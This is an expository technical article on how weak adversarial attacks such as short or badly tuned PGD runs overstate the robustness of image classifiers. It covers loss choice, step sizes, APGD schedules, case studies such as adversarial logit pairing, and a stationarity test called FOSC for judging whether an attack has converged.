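# How failed attacks overstate model robustness, and how stationarity and feasibility checks help to detect it

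## Robust accuracy and the attack that estimates it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Most research on the subject deals with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Researchers usually measure robustness by experiment. An optimisation procedure called an attack searches slightly altered versions of each test picture for one that the model gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust at that picture. If it finds none, evaluators ordinarily count the picture as robust, even though the attack may have missed one because it searched poorly.

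### Inputs, norms and the budget

A classifier takes an input x and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. For a picture, x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people can read as probabilities. It keeps the logits in the same order, so it never changes the prediction.

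An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies close to a correctly classified one. The difference between the two can be very small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Three norms are commonly used to measure how close a changed image is to the original. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. They can rank the same changes differently. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Changing one value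 from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on all three. The first change is nearly invisible and the second is a single bright dot, but the dot is about thirty times larger by the ℓ∞ norm.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the evaluation allows, and it means little without the norm used to measure it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR images. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, so it does not cover changes outside the budget. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that a real adversary can use such changes, for instance by rotating the picture, and treats this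 gap as a separate source of error. The remaining, narrower question is whether an evaluation measures robust accuracy correctly for its chosen budget.

### Two ways to pose the search

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, write the attack as a constrained optimisation problem in two forms. Let f be the model, y the true class, x′ the altered picture, d the distance and ℓ a loss, that is, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The max-loss form fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging picture inside it:

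maximise ℓ(y, f(x′)) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and every pixel value of x′ in [0, 1].

The attack returns an image within the budget ε and the model's loss on that image. The model's prediction on the image shows whether the attack succeeded, so each input gives a yes or no for that ε.

The min-radius form fixes the misclassification and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to max over i ≠ y of fᵢ(x′) ≥ f_y(x′) and every pixel value of x′ in [0, 1],

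where fᵢ is the logit of class i. This time the result is a picture on or beyond the model's decision boundary, together with its distance from the original. The smallest distance that can occur is the robustness radius of the input. With a radius for every test input, an evaluator can work out robust accuracy at any budget, simply by counting the inputs whose radius exceeds it.

That extra information matters when people compare models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plot robust accuracy against ε in *Adversarial Frontiers* and show that the curves of two models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on ε. When they moved ε away from the value that a public leaderboard uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

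The min-radius form is the older of the two. It is also harder to solve, because its constraint contains the whole network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the problem for a chosen wrong class and replaced the constraint with a penalty in the objective. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but it gives only an approximation for a neural network. Other attacks replace the decision boundary with a flat approximation at each step and project onto it. FAB, one of the four attacks in the widely used AutoAttack ensemble, works this way.

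### Projected gradient descent

For the max-loss form the usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train them. The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss; on the loss itself it climbs. It starts from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget, and repeats three operations:

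1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one number per pixel value, which says how fast the loss would rise if that value went up.
2. Take a step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each number and moves every pixel value up or down by the same step size α.
3. Project. If the step has left the allowed set, replace the point with the nearest allowed one.

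In symbols, x′_new = P(x′_old + α · sign(∇ℓ(x′_old))), where P is the projection. If a pixel starts at 0.500, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a step size α of 0.010 and a gradient that stays positive, the first three steps move it to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The fourth step would take it to 0.540, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back at 0.531. It stays there until the gradient changes sign.

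Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value. For ℓ2, Liang and colleagues project first onto the valid pixel range and then onto the ball of radius ε, which at least yields an allowed picture. For most other distances, no formula for the projection exists and PGD does not apply. The loop ends after a preset number of steps (the iteration limit), or sooner if the program checks for misclassification and finds it.

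### Which loss to climb

PGD needs a loss with a useful gradient, and the quantity of real interest has none: "right" or "wrong" jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else. Attacks therefore climb a substitute. The most common is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. With logits z it reads

cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

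The margin loss compares the true class with its strongest rival:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y.

It is positive exactly when some wrong class has overtaken the true one. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and with more than two classes it can be high while the prediction is still correct. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a case of this kind. Here it is with ten classes and two pictures, A and B, both within the budget:

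| Picture | Probability of true class | Largest rival | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.10 | correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.04 | wrong |

Cross-entropy is higher at A than at B, so an attack that maximises it can solve its optimisation problem perfectly and still miss the adversarial example at B. Similarly, when Xia and colleagues ran PGD with cross-entropy against a CIFAR-10 network, they found that some failed attacks had raised the loss at least as much as successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the probability had spread over several classes, but no wrong class had become the most probable.

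The margin loss avoids this defect. Robey and colleagues prove that its maximum, over all wrong classes and all allowed changes, is above zero if and only if an adversarial example exists. This result applies to the true maximum, which no gradient method is guaranteed to find on a neural network. The choice of loss also affects the reported robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) ran their best fixed-step version of PGD on 43 models with each loss. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss.

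### Why the error has one direction

A valid adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input. Anyone can verify it by measuring the change, confirming that the pixel values are in range and running the model once, however crude the attack that produced it. A failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because there are far too many allowed pictures to try one by one, and practical attacks test only a few hundred or a few thousand. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly under an ℓp budget is NP-hard (in effect, intractable as the problem grows) even for single-layer networks.

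Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the model classifies 900 of them correctly. An adversarial example exists within ε for 400 of those 900, so the other 500 are robust and robust accuracy is 50%. The attack finds an adversarial example for 300 of the 400. This leaves 600 surviving inputs, which are correctly classified inputs for which the attack returned no valid adversarial example. The evaluator therefore reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The survivors include the 100 vulnerable images that the attack missed, but the evaluator cannot tell from the list of survivors which ones they are.

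Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, provided that every attack success it counts is valid. Running a second attack on the inputs where the first one failed can lower the figure but not raise it, as long as the evaluator keeps the first attack's successes. If the evaluator counts perturbations that exceed the budget, the measured figure can fall below the true value.

More test data does not correct the error from a weak attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this measurement with ordinary testing, where the average loss on a held-out set is an unbiased estimate and its errors cancel as the set grows. A weak attack's error always makes the model look more robust than it is, so testing on ten times as many images would only give a more precise estimate of the same 60%.

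The gap can be much wider than ten points. Defensive distillation, a training method proposed as a defence, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. Uesato and colleagues reduced the measured robust accuracy of a defence for ImageNet photographs from 75% to 0%. Both defences happened to defeat particular attacks, and they are unlikely to be exceptions. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases. For 13 models, it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

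The same reasoning applies to the min-radius form. The distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the robustness radius, because a closer adversarial example may exist. If an input's true radius is 0.020 and the attack returns 0.035, an evaluator using a budget of 0.031 will wrongly count the input as robust.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the prediction. The share of inputs on which it succeeds, called the certified accuracy, can never exceed the accuracy that an attack measures, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes for AutoAttack. Verifiers can understate robustness. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier that relies on loose approximations will fail to certify inputs that are robust. If a verifier certified 420 of the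 1,000 images above, we would know that robust accuracy lies between 42% and 60%.

### Why an input survives

An input can survive an attack for three reasons. There may be no adversarial example within the budget. There may be one that the search would have reached with more steps. Or there may be one that the search would never have reached because it got stuck.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely between inputs. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that fooling an undefended ImageNet network took a median of three steps, but that some images require thousands.

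Searches get stuck in several ways. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that end up in flat regions of the loss that contain no adversarial example. An attack on cross-entropy is also stuck once it reaches picture A in the table, even though it has found the maximum. Doldo and colleagues often saw PGD fall into a cycle in which the step overshoots, the projection brings the point back to the edge of the budget, and the attack alternates between the same two pictures forever. Cycles are hard to interpret because they occurred frequently on inputs that the researchers took to be robust. A cycle shows that this run of PGD will never succeed, but not whether the input is robust or the search is trapped.

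Some evidence suggests that PGD rarely gets stuck at poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that other gradient methods were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with far higher loss might exist. The experiment is good evidence about the losses that gradient steps can reach on those networks, but weaker evidence about whether higher maxima exist. It also measures cross-entropy, which need not track misclassification.

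The remedy depends on why the attack failed. A stationarity test checks whether any small allowed change to the input would still raise the loss. It can reveal a search that stopped too early, but a stuck search and a robust input may both pass it. Suppose that, of the 100 images missed in the example, 70 needed more steps and 30 had trapped the search. A longer run would lower the reported robust accuracy from 60% to 53%, and additional steps would not lower it further.

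## Choosing steps and step size, and the cost of stopping too early

The step size α and the number of steps limit how far PGD can search. Under an ℓ∞ budget, their product is the farthest any pixel value can move. Evaluators often choose both numbers by convention. As recently as September 2026, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* described ten-step PGD as the standard choice and used it as the main attack because it needs little compute.

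### Steps that are too short

Suppose an attack has a budget of 8/255 and takes ten steps, each moving a pixel value up or down by 0.5/255. After ten steps, the value is at most 5/255 from where it started, so a run that begins at the original image cannot reach the edge of the budget. The evaluator reports a result for 8/255 but has searched only as far as 5/255.

Starting from a random point only partly helps. A pixel value that starts at −8/255 from the original can only get to −3/255, but finding an adversarial example may require moving it to +8/255. At this step size, it takes 16 steps to move a pixel value from the original to the edge of the allowed range and 32 to move it from one edge to the other.

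Even these counts hold only if the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. When the sign changes, the pixel moves back toward its starting value. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes left the effective budget well below ε, and chose a better one by modelling the attack's path as a random walk. After T steps, a random walk is typically about √T step lengths from its start, so under this model the ten steps above would move a pixel value by only about 1.6/255. A real attack usually moves pixels farther than that because the gradient carries information, but it rarely moves every pixel steadily in one direction.

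PGD can come out weaker than FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, if its steps are too short. This happened in a paper on cybersecurity classifiers, and reviewers found it odd because PGD repeats the single large step of FGSM in smaller steps and ought to be stronger. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a follow-up to that paper, traces the result to the step size. The researchers kept the number of steps at ten and tried five step sizes between 0.005 and 0.10. PGD grew stronger with every increase and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. They now recommend a step size equal to the perturbation budget divided by the number of steps. That is a bare minimum, because a pixel value that starts at the original then reaches the edge of the allowed range only if all its steps go the same way.

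### Steps that are too large

Large steps approach the best value quickly but then keep overshooting it. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel value is 3.2/255 above its original, and PGD takes steps of 2/255. The value rises to 2/255 above the original, then to 4/255, and alternates between the two for as long as the attack runs, never coming closer to the best value than 0.8/255. Steps of 0.5/255 would take longer to get there but would come within 0.2/255 of it. With steps of 16/255, twice the budget, the value would jump back and forth between the edges of the allowed range.

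*Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in attacks on models that answer questions about images. On five samples, the loss of fixed-step PGD improved at first but began to swing widely after 100 to 200 steps, so the attack could succeed at one step and fail at the next. Shrinking the step size during the run reduced the swings. Five samples are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show why an attack should save any valid adversarial example it finds, because it can lose an earlier success if it returns only its last point.

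No single step size is always best. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, compares PGD step sizes from ε down to ε/75 over 150 iterations. On average, ε/10 worked best under ℓ∞, and ε/4 was at or near the best under ℓ2. Croce and Hein later compared three step sizes on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The strongest version of PGD most often used ε/4 with momentum. Momentum adds part of the previous movement to each new step. On some models with misleading gradients, the much larger step of 2ε worked best.

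### How APGD sets its step size

APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, sets the step size by fixed rules, so the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, N. APGD starts with large steps that explore the whole allowed set and reduces them when progress slows.

The initial step size is 2ε. Each update takes an ordinary projected step, keeps three quarters of the resulting move, adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum, and projects again. At preset checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. The next interval is 19% of the iterations, and each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

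At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

In the first interval of a 100-iteration run, at least 17 of the 22 steps must raise the loss to avoid a reduction in step size under the first condition. The second condition detects cycles that the first misses. For example, an attack could repeatedly follow one large decrease in the loss with three small increases. Three quarters of its steps would then raise the loss, but it would make no overall progress.

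Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, so that it searches more finely around the best candidate. With a budget of 8/255, halving the step at every checkpoint reduces it from 16/255 to 0.125/255 by iteration 93. Other attacks have adopted the rule, including the one in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022).

APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Compared with the best single fixed-step version, it lowered average robust accuracy by about one percentage point with either loss, to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss made a much larger difference, about 4.5 points for APGD.

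APGD adapts its step size but has no convergence test, so it stops after a fixed number of iterations N (100 in AutoAttack) even if the loss is still rising. N also affects when the step size can change, because the checkpoints at which APGD decides whether to reduce it are set as fractions of N. Croce and Hein found that with a larger N, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 500-iteration run after 100 iterations is therefore not equivalent to completing a 100-iteration run.

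### When APGD and FAB find their best value

Liang and colleagues examined whether AutoAttack's default iteration limits are high enough. They ran APGD and FAB on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They raised the limit to 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, and recorded the iteration at which APGD found its highest loss and the one at which FAB found its smallest distance to an input the model misclassifies.

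The iteration that gave the best result varied widely from image to image. In many runs it came after AutoAttack's default limit, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the default mostly ends the optimisation too early. They add that even 500 and 1,000 iterations can be too few. A single limit for all images will waste steps on some and stop too soon on others. They prefer a solver such as PyGRANSO, which stops on each image when its solution meets set tolerances.

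The evidence about APGD is weaker than it first appears. If Liang and colleagues raised the limit through APGD's own setting for N, the checkpoints also moved later. The first checkpoint would then come at iteration 110 in the CIFAR-10 runs and at iteration 220 in the ImageNet-100 runs. At iteration 100, where the default run ends, APGD would still have been taking its initial steps of 2ε and would not yet have started the fine search that usually produces the highest loss. This schedule would produce its best values late in the run under almost any limit. A fairer test would compare the final results of complete 100-iteration and 500-iteration runs on the same images.

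Finding a better value later in the run also doesn't always change whether an image counts as robust. APGD may raise the loss on an image that is already misclassified, or raise it on a surviving image without any wrong class overtaking the true one. At a budget of 0.031, an image still counts as robust if FAB reduces the distance from 0.035 to 0.033, but not if it reduces it to 0.030. Liang and colleagues report when the best values occurred, but not how many images stopped counting as robust as a result. Their experiment therefore shows that the optimisation was often unfinished, but doesn't measure how much this inflated robust accuracy.

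Other results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model and on how short the original run was:

- Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reported 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet under ten iterations of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000. Almost a quarter of the accuracy measured by the short attack disappeared.
- For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the original evaluation had used a PGD variant with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, up to 36,000 steps per image. It gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack, at a much lower cost, gave 52.84%.
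- In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which attacks classifiers of tables rather than images, additional iterations of a gradient attack had little effect on most conventional models. They seemed to matter more for the large pretrained ones.

AutoAttack combines many runs with different losses and target classes, so the CIFAR-10 comparison does not show that a single run of 100 iterations is enough. An evaluator can check whether it is enough for a particular model by rerunning the attack with a much higher iteration limit on the images where it failed, and counting how many times it now succeeds.

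Most of the extra computation goes to images that the attack cannot break. An attack that stops on success takes few steps on easy images, but it runs to the full limit on each image it cannot break. If 500 images remain unbroken after 1,000 iterations each, the attack has computed 500,000 gradients on them. Doldo and colleagues try to reduce this computation by detecting when a fixed-step run has begun to repeat itself.

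### Adversarial logit pairing under longer attacks

One defence shows how much an attack with too few steps can overstate robustness. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on ordinary and attacked versions of the same picture and penalised differences between the two sets of logits. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks were targeted, so each had to make the model choose one particular wrong class.

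Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. At that size, a pixel value needs eight steps to move from its original value to the edge of its allowed range, which leaves only two steps to correct its course. From a random start, it may need 16 steps to reach the opposite edge, which is more than the ten available.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that the original team had released. The accompanying code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 cut accuracy significantly. They also wrote their own PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At the same budget of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attack's target class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

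Their plots of the loss around test images suggest why. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface near the original image lower and bumpier, so gradient steps made slower progress. The attack generally needed more steps than on an ordinary network, but it eventually reduced both networks to roughly zero accuracy.

The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% is not a clean before-and-after comparison. The original team told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from different models, which it had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, fill this gap by attacking the same models with progressively stronger settings. One was a released logit-pairing model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Another used logit squeezing, a cheaper relative of the method that penalises large logits, on MNIST, a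 set of handwritten digits. Their results for these two models and for two networks with plain adversarial training are as follows:

| Model | Short run | Longer run, larger steps | Longer run with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Released logit-pairing model, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
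| Adversarial training, Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the budget was 76.5/255. The short run took 40 steps of 2.55/255, the longer one took 200 steps of 50/255, and the last column repeats the longer one from 10,000 random starting points. On Tiny ImageNet, the budget was 16/255 and the attacks were targeted. The short run took 10 steps of 2/255, the longer one took 400 steps of 4/255, and the last column uses 100 starting points.

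On Tiny ImageNet, the logit-pairing model looks more robust than the adversarially trained model under the short attack, but under the strongest attack it has less than a quarter of that model's accuracy. An attack that is too weak can therefore mislead even someone who only wants to compare models.

Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together, so their table shows the combined effect of the two, separate from the effect of restarts. For logit squeezing, a longer run with larger steps lowered accuracy under attack by 31.6 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. A single long run therefore missed many adversarial examples that could be found only from certain starting points. Adversarial logit pairing held up better on MNIST, where models trained with it kept between 85.7% and 89.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as with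 ordinary adversarial training.

### Stronger attacks without longer runs

Uesato and colleagues also removed most of the robustness that several defences had claimed, but their attacks on these defences ran for at most 100 iterations and often finished in fewer than ten. They changed what the attack optimised and how it found a direction. They first reproduced the original kind of attack on five defences and then applied their own:

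| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which repairs inputs with a generative model | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA on the whole system |
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient steps on the average loss |
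| Denoising network before the classifier | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% | SPSA in addition to PGD |

The original attacks on the first four defences optimised against a substitute, such as the classifier without its protective first stage, and relied on the result also fooling the complete system. Even if a thousand more steps had found the substitute's exact maximum, they might still have missed the defended model's adversarial examples. For the denoising network, running PGD on both stages as a single network was enough to find them.

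Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs no gradient. It changes the input slightly in random directions, measures how the loss changes, and uses the results to estimate a direction that increases the loss. It works on operations such as JPEG compression, where the ordinary gradient does not exist. Against adversarial training, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

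SPSA also shows that the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's effort. In a separate test on an undefended ImageNet network, Uesato and colleagues kept the maximum at 300 iterations and varied how many estimates they averaged in each. The network's accuracy was 29% with a batch of 256 and 0% with a batch of 8,192.

### Why a flat loss curve is weak evidence

Many evaluators judge whether an attack ran long enough by plotting its loss against the number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does this for a 20-step PGD attack with a step size of ε/4. The loss levelled off before the last step, and the paper infers that 20 steps were enough to approximate convergence. A curve that is still rising at the end proves that the run was too short, and Pintor and colleagues use the curve's shape in an automatic warning. A curve that has levelled off is much less reliable evidence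 that the run was long enough.

The loss can level off because the step is too large to make further progress. In the example with steps of 2/255, the best loss stops improving after the second step, although a better point lies between the two that the attack keeps visiting. Croce and Hein saw the same thing when they ran PGD with momentum on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. Whatever the step size, the runs tended to flatten out below the loss that APGD reached, so each curve viewed alone would have looked as if the attack had converged.

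Evaluators usually plot the mean loss over all test images, and this average also hides the few images whose result could still change. In the earlier example, 70 of the 600 surviving images needed only more steps for the attack to succeed. If the loss on each of those 70 were still rising by 0.01 per step and the loss on the other 530 had stopped rising, the mean over all 600 would rise by about 0.001 per step, which is hard to see on a plot whose axis runs from 0 to 3.

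A curve can also be flat from the start. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD does not move. For one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, restored the gradient and made the same 100-iteration attack much more effective.

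## Testing whether a projected-gradient attack has reached a stationary point

The gradient at PGD's final image is better evidence of convergence than a flat loss curve. If some small allowed change to that image would still raise the loss, the search is unfinished. If no such change would raise the loss to first order, ignoring curvature, the image is a stationary point.

### The conditions at a constrained maximum

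Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each pixel value has its own limits, independent of the other values. If xᵢ is the value in the original image, the lower limit is aᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) and the upper limit is bᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε). Let x′ be the altered image and gᵢ the derivative of the loss with respect to x′ᵢ.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions attach a number called a multiplier to each limit: μᵢ to the upper one and νᵢ to the lower one. At a maximum, a multiplier usually gives the rate at which the best loss would rise if its limit moved outward. Madabhushi, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Learned Preconditioning for a Primal–Dual Interior-Point Method*, write out the conditions for minimisation problems with lower and upper bounds. With the sign changed for an attack that maximises the loss, they are:

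1. Stationarity: gᵢ = μᵢ − νᵢ. Any slope that remains in the loss must be balanced by the multiplier of a limit.
2. Feasibility: aᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ bᵢ. The picture stays within the budget and the valid pixel range.
3. Non-negative multipliers: μᵢ ≥ 0 and νᵢ ≥ 0. A limit can only hold a value back from going further out. It cannot account for a slope that points back into the allowed set.
4. Complementary slackness: μᵢ(bᵢ − x′ᵢ) = 0 and νᵢ(x′ᵢ − aᵢ) = 0. A limit can have a non-zero multiplier only if the pixel value is exactly at that limit.

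Together, these conditions mean that for each pixel value, either the derivative of the loss with respect to it is zero, or it is at its upper limit and raising it would increase the loss, or it is at its lower limit and lowering it would increase the loss.

An ℓ2 budget puts a single constraint on the whole image. Leaving the pixel range aside, an image on the edge of the budget is stationary if the gradient is zero or points straight away from the original. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, describe a continuous version of PGD that moves along this edge and stops when the gradient is parallel to the line from the original image. The KKT conditions also require a non-negative multiplier, which rules out a gradient that points straight back at the original, because shrinking the perturbation slightly would then raise the loss.

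Every local maximum where the loss has a gradient satisfies the four conditions, but other points can too. A saddle point has a zero gradient, but the loss rises from it in some directions and falls in others. Haldar and Song note that their procedure can stop at one. A minimum inside the allowed set also satisfies the conditions. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a point that satisfies them must be a local maximum if every pixel value is at a limit and every derivative is non-zero and points outward, because any small allowed move then lowers the loss.

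### Why the gradient norm is the wrong test

In unconstrained optimisation, the usual test for a stationary point is whether the gradient is close to zero. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, reject this test for attacks because the perturbation is constrained. An attack often ends at the edge of the perturbation budget because the loss is still rising there, so the gradient at the solution can be large.

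Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is an extreme case. Haldar and Song confirm that its exact worst-case perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class, so an attack that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the gradient four times as long. The gradient is longest at the solution, so a test that treats a short gradient as evidence of convergence would score the solution worse than any other point in the allowed set.

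The distance PGD moves in each step is no better as a test, because it depends on the step size. A run with tiny steps barely moves even when it is far from a maximum, and a run caught in a cycle moves a long way at every step without making progress.

### Deriving FOSC

Wang and colleagues propose a score called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest increase in loss that the current gradient predicts for any move within the allowed set. They took the idea from the Frank-Wolfe gap, a convergence measure from 1956.

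For a small move from x′ to another picture z, the loss changes by about ⟨z − x′, g⟩. This is the inner product: multiply the change in each pixel value by its derivative and add up the results. FOSC takes the largest value that this estimate reaches over the allowed set X:

FOSC(x′) = max over z in X of ⟨z − x′, g⟩.

It can't be negative, because z = x′ is always allowed and gives zero. To find the maximum under an ℓ∞ budget, split the move into two parts that meet at the original picture x:

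⟨z − x′, g⟩ = ⟨z − x, g⟩ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩.

The last term does not depend on z. The other is largest when each pixel value of z is ε above its original where the derivative is positive and ε below it where the derivative is negative. Each value then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and these contributions add up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Hence

FOSC(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩.

The first term is the most that any perturbation within the budget could gain along this gradient, and the second is what the current perturbation already gains. For an ℓ2 budget, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient replaces the ℓ1 norm. If the perturbation is on the edge of that budget, the score equals ε‖g‖₂(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The score is zero if they point the same way and 2ε‖g‖₂ if they point in opposite directions.

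### Respecting the pixel range

The formula of Wang and colleagues accounts for the budget but not for the requirement that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If an attack also enforces that range, the formula includes moves that the attack can't make. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.98 under a budget of 8/255 and has risen to 1. The budget alone would let it rise to about 1.011, so if its derivative is 5, the formula still includes a possible gain of about 0.057. More steps won't remove this contribution. The effect can be large on MNIST, where many pixels are completely black and the usual budget is 0.3.

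The remedy is to use the limits aᵢ and bᵢ and add up one contribution per pixel value:

FOSC(x′) = Σᵢ max( gᵢ(bᵢ − x′ᵢ), gᵢ(aᵢ − x′ᵢ) ).

The contribution is the absolute value of the derivative times the distance to the upper bound if the derivative is positive, or to the lower bound if it is negative.

This version also shows how FOSC relates to the KKT conditions. If we set μᵢ to gᵢ where the derivative is positive, νᵢ to −gᵢ where it is negative, and all other multipliers to zero, then stationarity and non-negativity hold, and FOSC equals the total violation of complementary slackness. A feasible picture therefore satisfies the KKT conditions if and only if its FOSC is zero.

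For an ℓ2 budget combined with the pixel range, the maximum can't be written as an equally simple sum, because all the pixels share one budget. A one-dimensional search over the budget's Lagrange multiplier can still find it.

### A worked example with two pixel values

For example, if a picture has two pixel values, both initially 0.5, a budget of 0.1 lets each value lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The attack has reached (0.6, 0.45), where the gradient is (2, −1).

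| Pixel value | Current value | Derivative | Room in the uphill direction | Contribution to FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.45 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

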